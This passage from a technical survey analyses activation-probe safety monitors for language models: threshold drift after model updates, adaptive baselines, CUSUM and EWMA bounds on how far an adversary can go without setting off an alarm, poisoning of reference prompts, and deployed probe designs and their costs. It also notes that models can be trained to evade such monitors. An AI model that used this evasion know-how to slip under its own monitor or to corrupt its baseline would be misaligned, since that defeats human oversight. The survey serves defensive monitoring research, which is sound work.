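Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) before and after the drop. The two z values come from the bell curve and depend on the false-alarm rate α and the desired chance of detection β. With a starting accuracy of 80%, a 20-turn average, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points with one conversation, 10 points with six conversations and 5 points with 18. Testing after every turn raises these minimums. In simulations of the actual detectors, the drop had to be about 50 points to be detected from one conversation, while the real drops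 were 10 to 30 points.

The formula assumes independent answers, but combining conversations should help with internal scores too. A model update or a new group of users affects many conversations at once, so its effect should be much easier to detect than drift within a single conversation.

### A new model under an old probe

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) kept probes unchanged while updating two small models in 12 ways. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and the least fragile were those that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually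 still in the activations, but in a different direction.

Shire and Kim set linear probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then measured the false-alarm rate at the same limit after each of 16 public updates. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, giving 18 comparisons. Duan didn't report the false-alarm rate at an unchanged limit.

In most of the first nine comparisons, a chat model replaced its base model, which only continues text. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. Most of the other nine comparisons involved new releases of chat models or successive stages of training. The rate at least doubled in two of these nine and fell by more than half in one.

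The largest rise in the false-positive rate, fifteenfold to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. If the scores followed a bell curve, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce about the same rise. AUROC fell only from 0.9170 to 0.9112, its largest change in any of the 18 comparisons. Recall rose from 39.6% to 79.1% because the scores of harmful prompts rose along with those of benign ones.

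When Shire and Kim replaced version 0.1 of Mistral's chat model with version 0.2, the scores moved the other way. False alarms fell by about 95%, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. This failure may be more dangerous, because an operator could see fewer false alarms and think the monitor had improved. It happened in only one comparison, so the study can't show how common it is.

Safety training may be especially likely to disturb a safety probe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate rose to 1.6 times its target after general training and to 21 times its target after safety training. Each figure comes from a single training run.

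All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer. Shire and Kim fed the first group of models plain text but used chat formatting for most of the second group, so they can't attribute the difference between the groups to the kind of update.

### Checking the old limit

An operator can test for this kind of damage without new labels by running the stored calibration prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim's check calculates the average μ and standard deviation σ of their scores before and after the update. It then uses a bell curve to estimate the false-alarm rate at the old limit T:

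estimated rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

Suppose a monitor's readings during normal behaviour follow a bell curve, and their average rises from 0 to 0.4 while their standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.2. With an alarm limit of 2.33, the estimated false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5.4%. The check on this rate raises an alarm if the rate at least doubles or falls to half or less, so it would raise one here.

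The table compares this check with three others. It covers 156 cases from the first nine comparisons at many layers. "Damaged" means the actual false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell to half or less.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the limit | 93.6% | 88.6% |
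| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test caught the most damage but also flagged nearly half of the harmless changes. It responds to changes in the middle of the distribution, even when the share of scores above the limit barely changes. Counting the prompts above the limit worked about as well as the bell-curve estimate and is easier to explain.

### Re-setting the limit

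The same stored prompts can be used to set a new limit. When Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 of them, the false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the first nine comparisons. Recall didn't always return to its old level. In the comparison with the largest rise, recall was 39.6% before the update, rose to 79.1% along with 15 times as many false alarms, and fell to 35.1% with the new limit.

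Duan recommends another repair, which maps the new activations back towards the old ones and leaves the probe unchanged. It restored enough of the lost AUROC to meet Duan's criteria in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim found that such mapping preserved AUROC but often left the false-alarm rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5. With one way of fitting the map, this happened in all nine of the first comparisons. An operator who uses this repair still has to check the alarm's limit.

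The stored prompts must also be free of harmful examples. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the limit is the tenth-highest score. If ten harmful prompts with high scores get into the set, they take the top ten places and push the limit above every benign score. In Shire and Kim's tests, the monitor then flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. In four of the nine comparisons, five such prompts were enough to reduce recall by 10 percentage points.

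Current traffic would be a more convenient source than stored prompts, but nobody has checked which requests in it are benign. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the limit at the same rank among unlabelled requests. It worked when harmful requests made up 1% of traffic both before and after the update. When their share rose to 5%, the extra harmful requests filled the highest ranks and raised the limit, and recall fell to between 20% and 32%.

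### Baselines that follow the data

An adaptive baseline continuously re-estimates normal behaviour. The simplest version uses a sliding window. Before each new reading, it calculates the average and standard deviation of, for example, the previous 200 readings, and sets the alarm limits three standard deviations above and below the average.

The operator has to choose the window's length. A short window adapts quickly but gives noisy estimates, while a long one keeps out-of-date readings. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which adjusts the length itself:

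1. Add the new reading to the window.
2. Try every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a certain amount, drop the oldest readings and test again.

For readings between 0 and 1, the basic version of the test uses the amount

ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ sets the false-alarm rate. With δ = 0.05 and 100 readings in each part, the averages must differ by 0.31. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 270 readings in each part. The window grows while behaviour is stable and shrinks after a change, so the shrinking can serve as an alarm. The guarantee assumes independent readings, so the correlation between tokens would undermine it. Şenol also tested ADWIN, but the first version left out part of the formula and never raised an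 alarm. A corrected version didn't change the study's conclusions.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows why some systems need an adaptive baseline. The paper simulates five AI agents that ask one another questions and remember the answers. Some of the right answers change over time, so the agents have to keep learning. The monitor uses the agents' answers, not their activations, and reduces the group's state to one number per step. When its limits were set using steps 100 to 300, the monitor later raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. The number mostly stayed within the limits when they were based on the previous 200 steps instead.

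The researchers then made one agent start giving a fixed, useless phrase at step 400, eventually in up to 75% of its replies. When this behaviour built up over 10 steps, the adaptive chart raised several alarms. When it built up over 800 steps, the limits moved with it and most readings stayed within them. Meanwhile, the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and settled at a lower level. An adversary could deliberately choose a slow pace, and a gradual fault would have the same effect.

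An alarm that compares each score with a sliding window of recent scores can miss a large change if it happens slowly. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and their average starts at 0 and rises by 0.001 per step. The average of the last 200 scores lags about 100 steps behind, so a new score is on average only 0.1 above this baseline. Its chance of crossing a limit three standard deviations above the baseline rises from 0.13% to about 0.18%, and stays there even after 10,000 steps, when the average score has risen by 10 standard deviations. A fixed limit at 3 would flag half of new scores by step 3,000, whether the drift was harmful or not.

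A sliding baseline can also absorb a sudden change. Helm and colleagues prove that, if readings are independent, a lasting shift can raise the alarm rate only until the window has filled with new readings. With a window of 200, a shift that hasn't raised an alarm within 200 steps looks normal from then on. CUSUM with the same sliding baseline has the same problem, because its inputs also return to normal, while CUSUM with a fixed baseline keeps adding up the harmless drift.

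If an alarm's baseline is updated to follow harmless drift, it also adapts to harm that develops slowly, so the alarm misses it. If the baseline is fixed, the alarm flags normal learning as a fault. Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can avoid both errors against every adversary. They expect this to apply to monitors that read activations, but they haven't tested any.

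The dilemma is hardest to resolve when the scores are the only evidence, because they don't show whether a drift is harmful. Rerunning stored prompts known to be benign provides more evidence. If their scores change after a model update, the cause must be the model or its settings, since the prompts are the same. This doesn't help with new users, whose requests may not resemble the stored prompts. For them, someone has to check a sample of recent traffic before that traffic becomes part of the baseline.

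### After the alarm

Xie argues that an alarm for changed behaviour is also a reason to doubt the monitor's own guarantees. After such an alarm, the operator may need to suspend the old calibration guarantee and rebuild it with new data. In the meantime, the operator could switch to a fallback system, send cases to human reviewers or turn off the affected feature.

This is more cautious than letting the baseline adapt automatically, because someone can look for the cause before accepting the new behaviour as normal. But it still depends on an alarm going off, so it misses drift that is too slow to trigger one.

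Xie also argues that monitoring should start with the observable history of prompts, responses and feedback, with internal states as an optional addition, because they are specific to one model and often hidden from outsiders. Shire and Kim's results show that depending on one model is risky, because an update can make a probe's alarm threshold unusable even when its ranking stays intact.

But Şenol's results show that observable signals can fail too. The replies stayed consistent while most of the answers were wrong, and only a comparison with the right answers revealed the decline. For an operator with access to the model, the better argument for starting with observable records is that people can check them. Reviewers can read a conversation and decide whether it was harmful, and operators need those judgments to train a probe and set its alarm limit.

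## How much can an adversary do without setting off each kind of alarm?

Drift has no aim, but an adversary who knows an alarm's limit can try to stay just below it. The operator then needs to know how far things can go before an alarm sounds. The answer depends on what the adversary controls:

- A user sends inputs, which influence the scores without setting them exactly.
- A contributor of reference data influences what the monitor treats as normal.
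- A supplier of model updates changes the activations that an existing probe reads.
- The monitored model computes the activations itself.

Researchers have shown that training can make a model evade activation monitors, and a bound on such a model's monitor scores, however tight, does not limit the harm it can do.

### Measuring damage instead of recall

Recall can't be used to compare alarms against an adversary who always stays below the threshold, because it is zero at every threshold. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) therefore measure the largest deviation an adversary can cause without setting off an alarm, and plot it against the mean time between false alarms. If two alarms give false alarms equally often, the better one permits a smaller deviation.

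Their work on a room-sized water treatment plant shows how much the two measures can differ. The plant keeps the water's pH near 7, and a pH below 5 damages its filters and pipes. A CUSUM based on a simple linear model of the plant caught every attack in a first round of tests. The researchers then assumed an adversary who knew the model, the rule and the limit. Even when the alarm used a more detailed linear model, this adversary could push the pH below 5 in under three minutes without setting it off. When the alarm used the best nonlinear model, this took over five minutes.

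### What each limit permits

If a fixed-threshold alarm goes off when a standardised score reaches 3, an adversary can, in the worst case, keep the score just below 3 at every step without setting it off. Over 100 steps, the scores would add up to almost 300 standard deviations.

CUSUM permits much less. At each step its sum changes by at least xₙ − k, because the reset at zero can only raise it. Over m steps, the sum therefore reaches at least x₁ + … + xₘ − mk. If it is still no higher than the limit h, then

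x₁ + … + xₘ ≤ h + mk

With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, the total over 100 steps is at most 55. A single score can be as high as 5.5 if the sum starts at zero, but the scores after it can then average at most 0.5 per step. The same kind of calculation gives the figures for the EWMA with λ = 0.2 and a limit of 0.98.

| Alarm | Most in one step | Most over 100 steps | Most per step in the long run |
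|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| EWMA | 4.9 | 102 | 0.98 |
| CUSUM | 5.5 | 55 | 0.5 |
| Cutoff and CUSUM together | 3 | 55 | 0.5 |

Running the cutoff and the CUSUM together limits both sudden and sustained deviations, but false alarms could then come as often as once in about 410 steps. Raising the cutoff to about 3.3 and the CUSUM threshold to about 5.7 brings the combined rate down to at most about one in 930, the rate of the original CUSUM alone. The largest deviations that avoid an alarm are then only slightly higher, at 3.3 in one step and a total of 55.7 over 100 steps.

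These bounds hold for any sequence of scores, including correlated ones, but correlation affects how high the operator has to set the limit. In the earlier example where each score lasts for ten tokens, a CUSUM needs a limit of about 28 to give one false alarm in 931 tokens, while a cutoff needs about 2.3. Over 100 tokens, an adversary can then reach a total score of 78 without setting off the CUSUM and 230 without setting off the cutoff, so the CUSUM's advantage shrinks from more than fivefold to threefold. The CUSUM also permits a single score of 28.5, which makes the extra cutoff much more important.

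The bounds assume an adversary who can set every score exactly. One who can only raise the average score by 0.5 would set off the CUSUM after about 38 steps on average, because of ordinary noise. Urbina and colleagues note a similar difference in industrial plants. An adversary who falsifies a sensor reading knows exactly what the detector will receive, but one who controls a pump can't fully predict the effect and so risks an alarm. A user who sends text to a language model is more like the adversary who controls the pump.

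A CUSUM that restarts with every conversation also gives a weaker guarantee than one that runs continuously. Twenty conversations of five turns each permit a total of 20 × 7.5, or 150, compared with 55 for a continuous CUSUM over the same 100 turns. An operator can restore the tighter bound for a single account by carrying the sum over from one conversation to the next, but this doesn't bound the total for an adversary who uses many accounts.

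### Evidence from industrial control

Studies of factories, water systems and power grids have tested this reasoning on real equipment and data. Urbina and colleagues compared a cutoff with a CUSUM in a water plant, using 20 undetected attacks that lasted about 40 minutes each. The plant's tank overflows if the true water level is 0.3 metres above the reported one when the inlet closes. The cutoff allowed large spills unless its limit was so low that false alarms were very frequent. The CUSUM prevented all spills while raising about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

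CUSUM also allowed smaller undetected deviations than a cutoff did, both in traffic from an American water utility with more than 100 controllers and in power grid simulations. The cutoff did better only in the grid simulations, at limits so low that false alarms came every two or three seconds. Yet most of the earlier detectors that the researchers surveyed kept no memory of past readings.

A better model of normal behaviour also reduced the deviation an adversary could cause without setting off an alarm. In the grid simulations, a model that used the control commands as well as past measurements reduced it by about a factor of ten. For the water utility, predicting two closely related signals together lowered the limit further, as long as the adversary controlled only one of them.

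*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives the long-run advantage of CUSUM over a fixed limit. Both detectors use the squared size of each prediction error. The first has a fixed limit α, and the CUSUM has an allowance b. In the long run, an adversary can hold the squared error at α under the fixed limit but only at b under the CUSUM, so the fixed limit permits a deviation √(α/b) times as large. For false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, this ratio is at least two. The result applies only to systems in which errors die out by themselves. In an unstable system, the deviation can grow indefinitely under either detector.

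*Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) also uses a CUSUM, and sets its allowance and limit from past errors. A monitor can also test whether the errors look random. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) shows that this test stops an adversary from building a small deviation into a large one by keeping every error on the same side of zero.

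The analogy with language models has a serious weakness, because a deviation in a water tank is itself the damage, while a probe's score is only a sign of harm. Bounding the score therefore limits the harm only if serious harm requires a high score. Industrial systems can have the same problem. Urbina and colleagues note that an adversary who controls every sensor and pump can keep the detector's readings normal while driving the plant into an unsafe state.

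### When the adversary supplies the reference data

All of these bounds assume that the adversary can't change the baseline, but it can if the detector updates the baseline with recent data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much protection a detector loses this way. Their detector flags any reading more than a fixed radius from the average of past readings. Every reading it accepts becomes part of that average, so an adversary can move the average by sending readings that the detector accepts.

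Suppose the detector starts with n readings and the adversary then sends i more, with no other traffic. If the detector keeps every reading, the average moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If it keeps only a fixed window of the latest n, the average can move by i/n radii. With n = 1,000, moving the average by three radii takes at least 19,000 readings if the detector keeps them all, but only 3,000 if it uses the window. Each new reading counts for less when the detector keeps them all, which makes it safer but also makes it adapt poorly to real change.

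Ordinary traffic gives much stronger protection. Let ν be the adversary's share of the readings and D the displacement so far, in radii. Each of the adversary's readings moves the average outward by 1/n, and each benign one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

D = ν/(1 − ν)

An adversary who supplies 5% of the readings can move the average by at most 0.053 radii, however long the attempt lasts. To move it by a full radius, the adversary must supply half of all readings.

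Kloft and Laskov tested this on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack. The adversary needed between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack calculated to need 15.2%, simulated attempts failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. These shares are low because the attacks started only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the normal region. A score that separates harm more clearly from normal behaviour would therefore make the baseline harder to corrupt.

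The formula isn't specific to web requests, so it should also apply to a monitor that measures an activation's distance from a running average. One person would find it hard to move a baseline built from all of a large service's traffic, but could more easily move a baseline built only from their own, because they supply every reading.

### Protecting the reference set

The simplest defence is a fixed reference set, which an adversary who only sends traffic can't alter. The set has to come from a trusted source, because a few harmful prompts in it can disable the monitor. They can do the same when an operator re-sets a limit after a model update.

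Operators who need an adaptive baseline can cap its updates. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new readings back, for a day for example, and using them to estimate the false-alarm rate before they enter the average. If the rate exceeds a cap α, the operator reloads a safe earlier version and stops updating. This matters because a moving average starts to reject benign readings, which then no longer pull it back. With the cap, the bound becomes

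D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For a 5% share of traffic and a 0.5% cap, the result is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. Harmless drift can also push the false-alarm rate above the cap.

An operator could also limit how far the baseline may ever move from a trusted starting point, since it could otherwise keep moving indefinitely. With a limit of 0.5 standard deviations, the CUSUM's bound over 100 steps rises from 55 to 105.

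A supplier of model updates is harder to guard against because stored benign prompts show only how an update changes benign scores. Shire and Kim simulated a supplier whose update weakens a probe on one chosen category of harmful prompts. They ran the simulation five times for each of three categories. In three of the five runs for one category, the update reduced recall by at least 10 percentage points without triggering the checks on AUROC or the estimated false-alarm rate.

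A check using a set of labelled harmful prompts, which the operator keeps private, caught all three. It looked for a fall in recall within each category of harm, using 47 to 99 prompts per category. Shire and Kim designed the check after seeing the attacks, and they didn't test it against an adversary who knew the prompts. The samples are also small. In a category with 47 prompts, a 10-point fall in recall is a difference of about five prompts. The check also covers only the categories of harm that someone has thought to include.

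### Activity spread over many requests

An adversary who sends inputs can also spread activity across many requests so that no single one looks unusual. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a 2026 workshop proposal at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes comparing whole batches of a model's internal states with an attack-free reference set. On a recorded set of jailbreaks, the proposed test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also identifies the features that make a batch unusual, and these separated the jailbreaks into direct requests and requests wrapped in a longer set-up.

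The proposal identifies dilution by benign traffic as a main difficulty, and a simple calculation shows how much it can hinder detection. Suppose each harmful request raises a score by one standard deviation, and the monitor compares the batch's average with the benign average. With a 1% false-alarm rate per batch, a 90% chance of detection requires the average to rise by 3.6 standard errors. The batch must therefore contain about 13/ε² requests, where ε is the harmful share.

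| Harmful share of requests | Batch size needed | Harmful requests in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300 | 130 |
| 1% | 130,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.1% | 13 million | 13,000 |

If harmful requests become ten times rarer, the batch has to be 100 times as large, and ten times as many harmful requests get through before the alarm goes off. The test also becomes very sensitive to harmless changes. A harmful share of 1% moves the average by only 0.01 standard deviations, and a slight change in what ordinary users ask about could move it just as far.

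A test that looks for small crowded regions can do much better than one that compares averages. Suppose the harmful requests all produce states in a region that contains only 0.1% of benign states. In a batch of 1,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, the region would contain about ten harmful states and one benign one, an excess that is easy to detect.

The monitor has to find that region first, and a search through many regions will turn up some that are crowded by chance. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, limit this problem by using only a few local detectors, which compete to cover different regions. They also run the whole search repeatedly on anomaly-free data to learn how large a result can arise by chance. They tested the method on problems such as scientific discovery and network intrusion,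 so its value for language-model traffic depends on whether harmful requests cluster.

### What recorded attacks leave unknown

Much of the evidence on activation monitors comes from tests on existing attacks. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) evaluated its defence on 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts from a public collection. Doda's jailbreaks used existing templates, the workshop proposal used a recorded dataset, and the company Reflection AI replayed recorded attacks to test its probe.

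These tests measure how well a monitor detects the attacks in the collection, not how much harm someone could do after learning which requests set off the alarm. As the water plant shows, a monitor can detect every attack in a fixed set and still provide only a weak guarantee. Comparing two monitors on recorded attacks may even rank them wrongly, if the one that catches more attacks also leaves an adversary more room to act below its limit.

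Urbina and colleagues' measure could fill this gap, but the system's designer has to choose the scale of harm. For a monitor of cyber misuse, the designer might give a test task to authorised testers who know how the monitor works, and measure harm by how much of the task they complete before the first alarm.

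## What do deployed monitors use, and what do their alarms cost?

A stricter limit is harder for an adversary to evade but interrupts more harmless users, so a company with millions of users has to decide how many interruptions it will accept. In 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Reflection AI published probe designs meant for large services. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already deployed systems that use a probe for the first check.

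All four designs combine information from several tokens into one score and raise an alarm if the score crosses a limit, so they lie between a fixed cutoff and a trajectory alarm. None of them adds up evidence the way a CUSUM does.

### Short memories

Anthropic's probe is meant to flag help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads all the model's layers at every token. During training, they average its log-odds over the latest 16 tokens, so that one unusual token is unlikely to flag a whole exchange.

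Suppose harmless tokens have log-odds of −5 and the limit is 0. A single stray token at +10 raises the 16-token average only to about −4.1. If the text turns harmful and each new token scores +5, the average crosses the limit at the ninth harmful token. Smoothing therefore suppresses isolated spikes but delays the alarm slightly. In deployment, Anthropic replaces the 16-token average with an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which stores only one number between tokens.

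The training labels cover whole exchanges, although a harmful exchange often begins with harmless text. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to give high scores to these harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the tokens with the highest smoothed scores. A harmless opening with a low score then adds almost nothing to the training loss, but a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange still adds a lot.

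They tested both changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, setting each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Either change alone helped, and the two together worked best, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding. The test compared ways of training the probe, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the moving average when the probe is in use.

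Google DeepMind needed probes that work on very long prompts, because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests probes on requests for help with cyberattacks hidden in large amounts of ordinary code. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, since training on long ones took 22 times the resources.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
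|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| EWMA, then the highest value | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest value of each learned feature | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then the highest value | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention over all tokens, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A plain average fails because a 100-token request is only about 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Attention learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but in a long enough prompt the ordinary tokens still outweigh them. If a suspicious token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 suspicious tokens have 91% of the total weight in a 10,000-token prompt but only 10% in a 900,000-token prompt.

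Taking the highest value avoids this dilution, but each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. Google DeepMind selected a compromise that calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and uses the highest of these averages. The rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful request, and a single stray token has less influence.

The researchers chose each probe's limit using short prompts, so the table compares the probes at different false-alarm rates. Still, the windowed probe misses only slightly more attacks than the two other short-prompt probes that use a highest value, and it raises a sixth to an eleventh as many false alarms.

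The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) does badly here because Google DeepMind trained its probe on plain averages over whole prompts and added the EWMA only afterwards, with half the weight on the latest token. Doda's attempt to take a maximum over tokens failed for a similar reason. Anthropic also uses an EWMA, but it trained its probe on smoothed scores from the start.

The windowed probe also has weaknesses unrelated to length. It missed 26.3% of attacks that build up over several turns and 42.5% of requests disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text, missed 13.5% and 20.7%, respectively.

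OpenAI's probe offers another way to limit dilution. Makelov, Xu and colleagues described it in November 2026, and Alfano and colleagues classify it as attention with decay. Attention of this kind needs only two running totals, which the monitor updates at every token. A simple way to add decay is to shrink both totals by a factor γ each time:

Nₜ = γNₜ₋₁ + aₜsₜ and Dₜ = γDₜ₋₁ + aₜ, with score Nₜ/Dₜ

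Here sₜ is the token's own score and aₜ is its attention weight. With γ = 1, old tokens keep their full weight. With γ = 0.99, a token's influence halves about every 69 tokens, and the total weight of ordinary tokens never exceeds that of 100 new ones, however long the prompt is. If all the attention weights are equal, the score approaches an EWMA with λ = 1 − γ. Alfano and colleagues don't give OpenAI's exact formula or decay rate.

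### What a longer memory adds

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe has the longest memory of the four. At each token, a small recurrent network updates a state of 128 numbers, which it carries through the whole conversation. Training determines what the state retains.

| Company | What the probe keeps from earlier tokens | How far back it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A moving average of scores | 16 tokens in training, fading in use |
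| Google DeepMind | Averages over short windows, and the highest so far | 10 tokens for each average |
| OpenAI | An attention-weighted average that fades | Depends on the rate of decay |
| Reflection AI | A learned state | The whole conversation |

Alfano and colleagues compared their recurrent probe with several others trained on the same labelled passages, including a small neural network that scores each token from its own activation and a probe that uses attention without decay. Both could average their scores over four tokens if that worked better on validation data, so the small network has little or no memory. The limits below allow alarms in at most 5% of benign validation sessions.

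| Probe | Harmful passages caught | Benign passages flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (Iris) | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Memoryless | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Attention | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |

The recurrent probe caught 10 percentage points more harmful passages than the memoryless one, but only 1.4 points more harmful sessions. The gap in passages is partly due to the recurrent probe's higher false-alarm rate. To compare the probes across false-alarm limits, the researchers also calculated AUROC over only false-alarm rates up to 10%, scaled so that 0.5 is chance. The recurrent probe scored 0.884 to the memoryless probe's 0.835 on passages, and 0.950 to 0.939 on sessions.

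So memory mainly helps to locate harm within a session. Harmful sessions in the test set contained almost nine harmful passages on average, and a monitor has to catch only one to flag the session. The memoryless probe can therefore miss many passages and still do well at flagging sessions.

Memory matters more when the operator allows fewer false alarms. With a false-alarm target of 1% of benign sessions, the recurrent probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and the memoryless probe caught 75.7%. Both flagged 0.98% of benign test sessions.

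Training labels had a much larger effect than memory on how well the probes located harmful requests. The researchers trained three matched pairs of recurrent probes, with one probe in each pair using a label for each passage and the other using one label for the whole session. In one pair, passage labels raised the partial AUROC for harmful requests from 0.641 to 0.900 but lowered it for sessions from 0.958 to 0.947. The other two pairs showed the same pattern. An operator who only wants to know which sessions to review may therefore do better with the cheaper session labels.

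The point in a session at which an alarm comes matters if the operator wants to interrupt a harmful action but let the session continue after the model refuses. In 56% of harmful sessions, the Iris probe's first alarm came during the first harmful passage. It came later in 28% and earlier in 10%, and the probe raised no alarm in the other 6%. Some of the early alarms may be due to labelling errors.

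Ordinary coding sessions showed no sign that a long memory causes false alarms by carrying high scores over into harmless work. With the same limits, the recurrent probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions, the memoryless probe 0.65% and the attention probe 1.62%.

### The cost in speed

A probe adds very little arithmetic, but users may still notice a delay because the server has to move activations to the probe and wait for its score. Alfano and colleagues measured the delay on a server with four graphics processors (GPUs), holding back each generated token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the GPUs, the median wait for the first token rose by about a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the server produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second.

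Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut that loss to 0.6%. However, the five GPUs then did slightly less work than the original four had done without the probe, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. Sharing makes better use of the hardware if the extra tenth of a second is acceptable.

An operator can avoid waiting for the probe by letting the model keep generating while the probe runs. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that supports both arrangements. An inline probe can stop a request before the next token. An asynchronous probe reads activations from a queue and adds no delay to the response, but some harmful text may reach the user before the alarm. If the model writes 50 tokens per second and the probe runs 200 milliseconds behind, the alarm comes 10 tokens late. This lag adds to any delay from smoothing or accumulation.

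Each arrangement also needs a rule for when the probe can't keep up. If an inline probe takes too long, the operator can let the text through unchecked ("fail open") or block it ("fail closed"). A monitor that fails closed will sometimes block harmless answers because the probe was slow, and users will experience these as false alarms. With an asynchronous probe, the queue may fill up. If the operator then drops some readings, a moving average or running sum loses the evidence in them.

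### When nearly every alarm is false

Anthropic tested its full system for a month, starting in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, meaning the system classified real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second stage, a text classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The full system marked 0.05% of the traffic for refusal.

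For every million exchanges, that means 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. Suppose 10 of the million are harmful. Even if the system catches all 10, only 2% of its refusals are correct, and 490 harmless exchanges end in a refusal. The largest possible share of correct alarms is the number of harmful exchanges divided by the number of alarms:

| Harmful exchanges per million | Most escalations that can be correct | Most refusals that can be correct |
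|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 500 | 0.9% | 100% |

A low share of correct refusals can still be acceptable. If one of those 10 exchanges would have helped someone build a weapon, preventing it may justify 490 unnecessary refusals. But the operator can't treat a refusal as proof of bad intent, for example by closing the user's account automatically.

The first stage also raises too many alarms for people to check them all. At five minutes each, the 500 refusals would take about 42 hours to review, and the 55,000 escalations would take about 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated steps that come before a human response when the company monitors its own internal agents: activation probes, a model that reviews the flagged activity, an investigative agent and an automated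 investigation.

These false-alarm rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's 0.05% is per exchange and the 5.4% for the Iris probe is per agent session, which can contain many exchanges. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.05% per exchange would mean interrupting about 1% of harmless sessions with 20 exchanges. The two companies also used different test data, so the remaining gap doesn't mean that one probe is five times as good as the other.

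Anthropic's refusal rate is lower than the 0.38% that the company had published for an earlier system, but little of that improvement came from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues report that two intermediate systems without probes had slightly lower refusal rates in production than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The probe mainly reduced the computation required. The final system needs 3.5% of the computation of the previous generation of classifiers, compared with 27.8% for the cascade without a probe.

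### A loose limit first, a strict one second

A probe that blocks requests by itself needs a high threshold, because each false alarm annoys a user. If a second check follows, a false alarm usually uses only a little extra computation. The operator can therefore lower the probe's threshold to catch more harm and rely on the second check to remove most of the false alarms.

Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve centered on 3. The second check catches 90% of the harmful exchanges that reach it and wrongly refuses 0.9% of the benign ones.

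| Design | Probe's limit | Benign exchanges escalated | Benign exchanges refused | Harmful exchanges refused |
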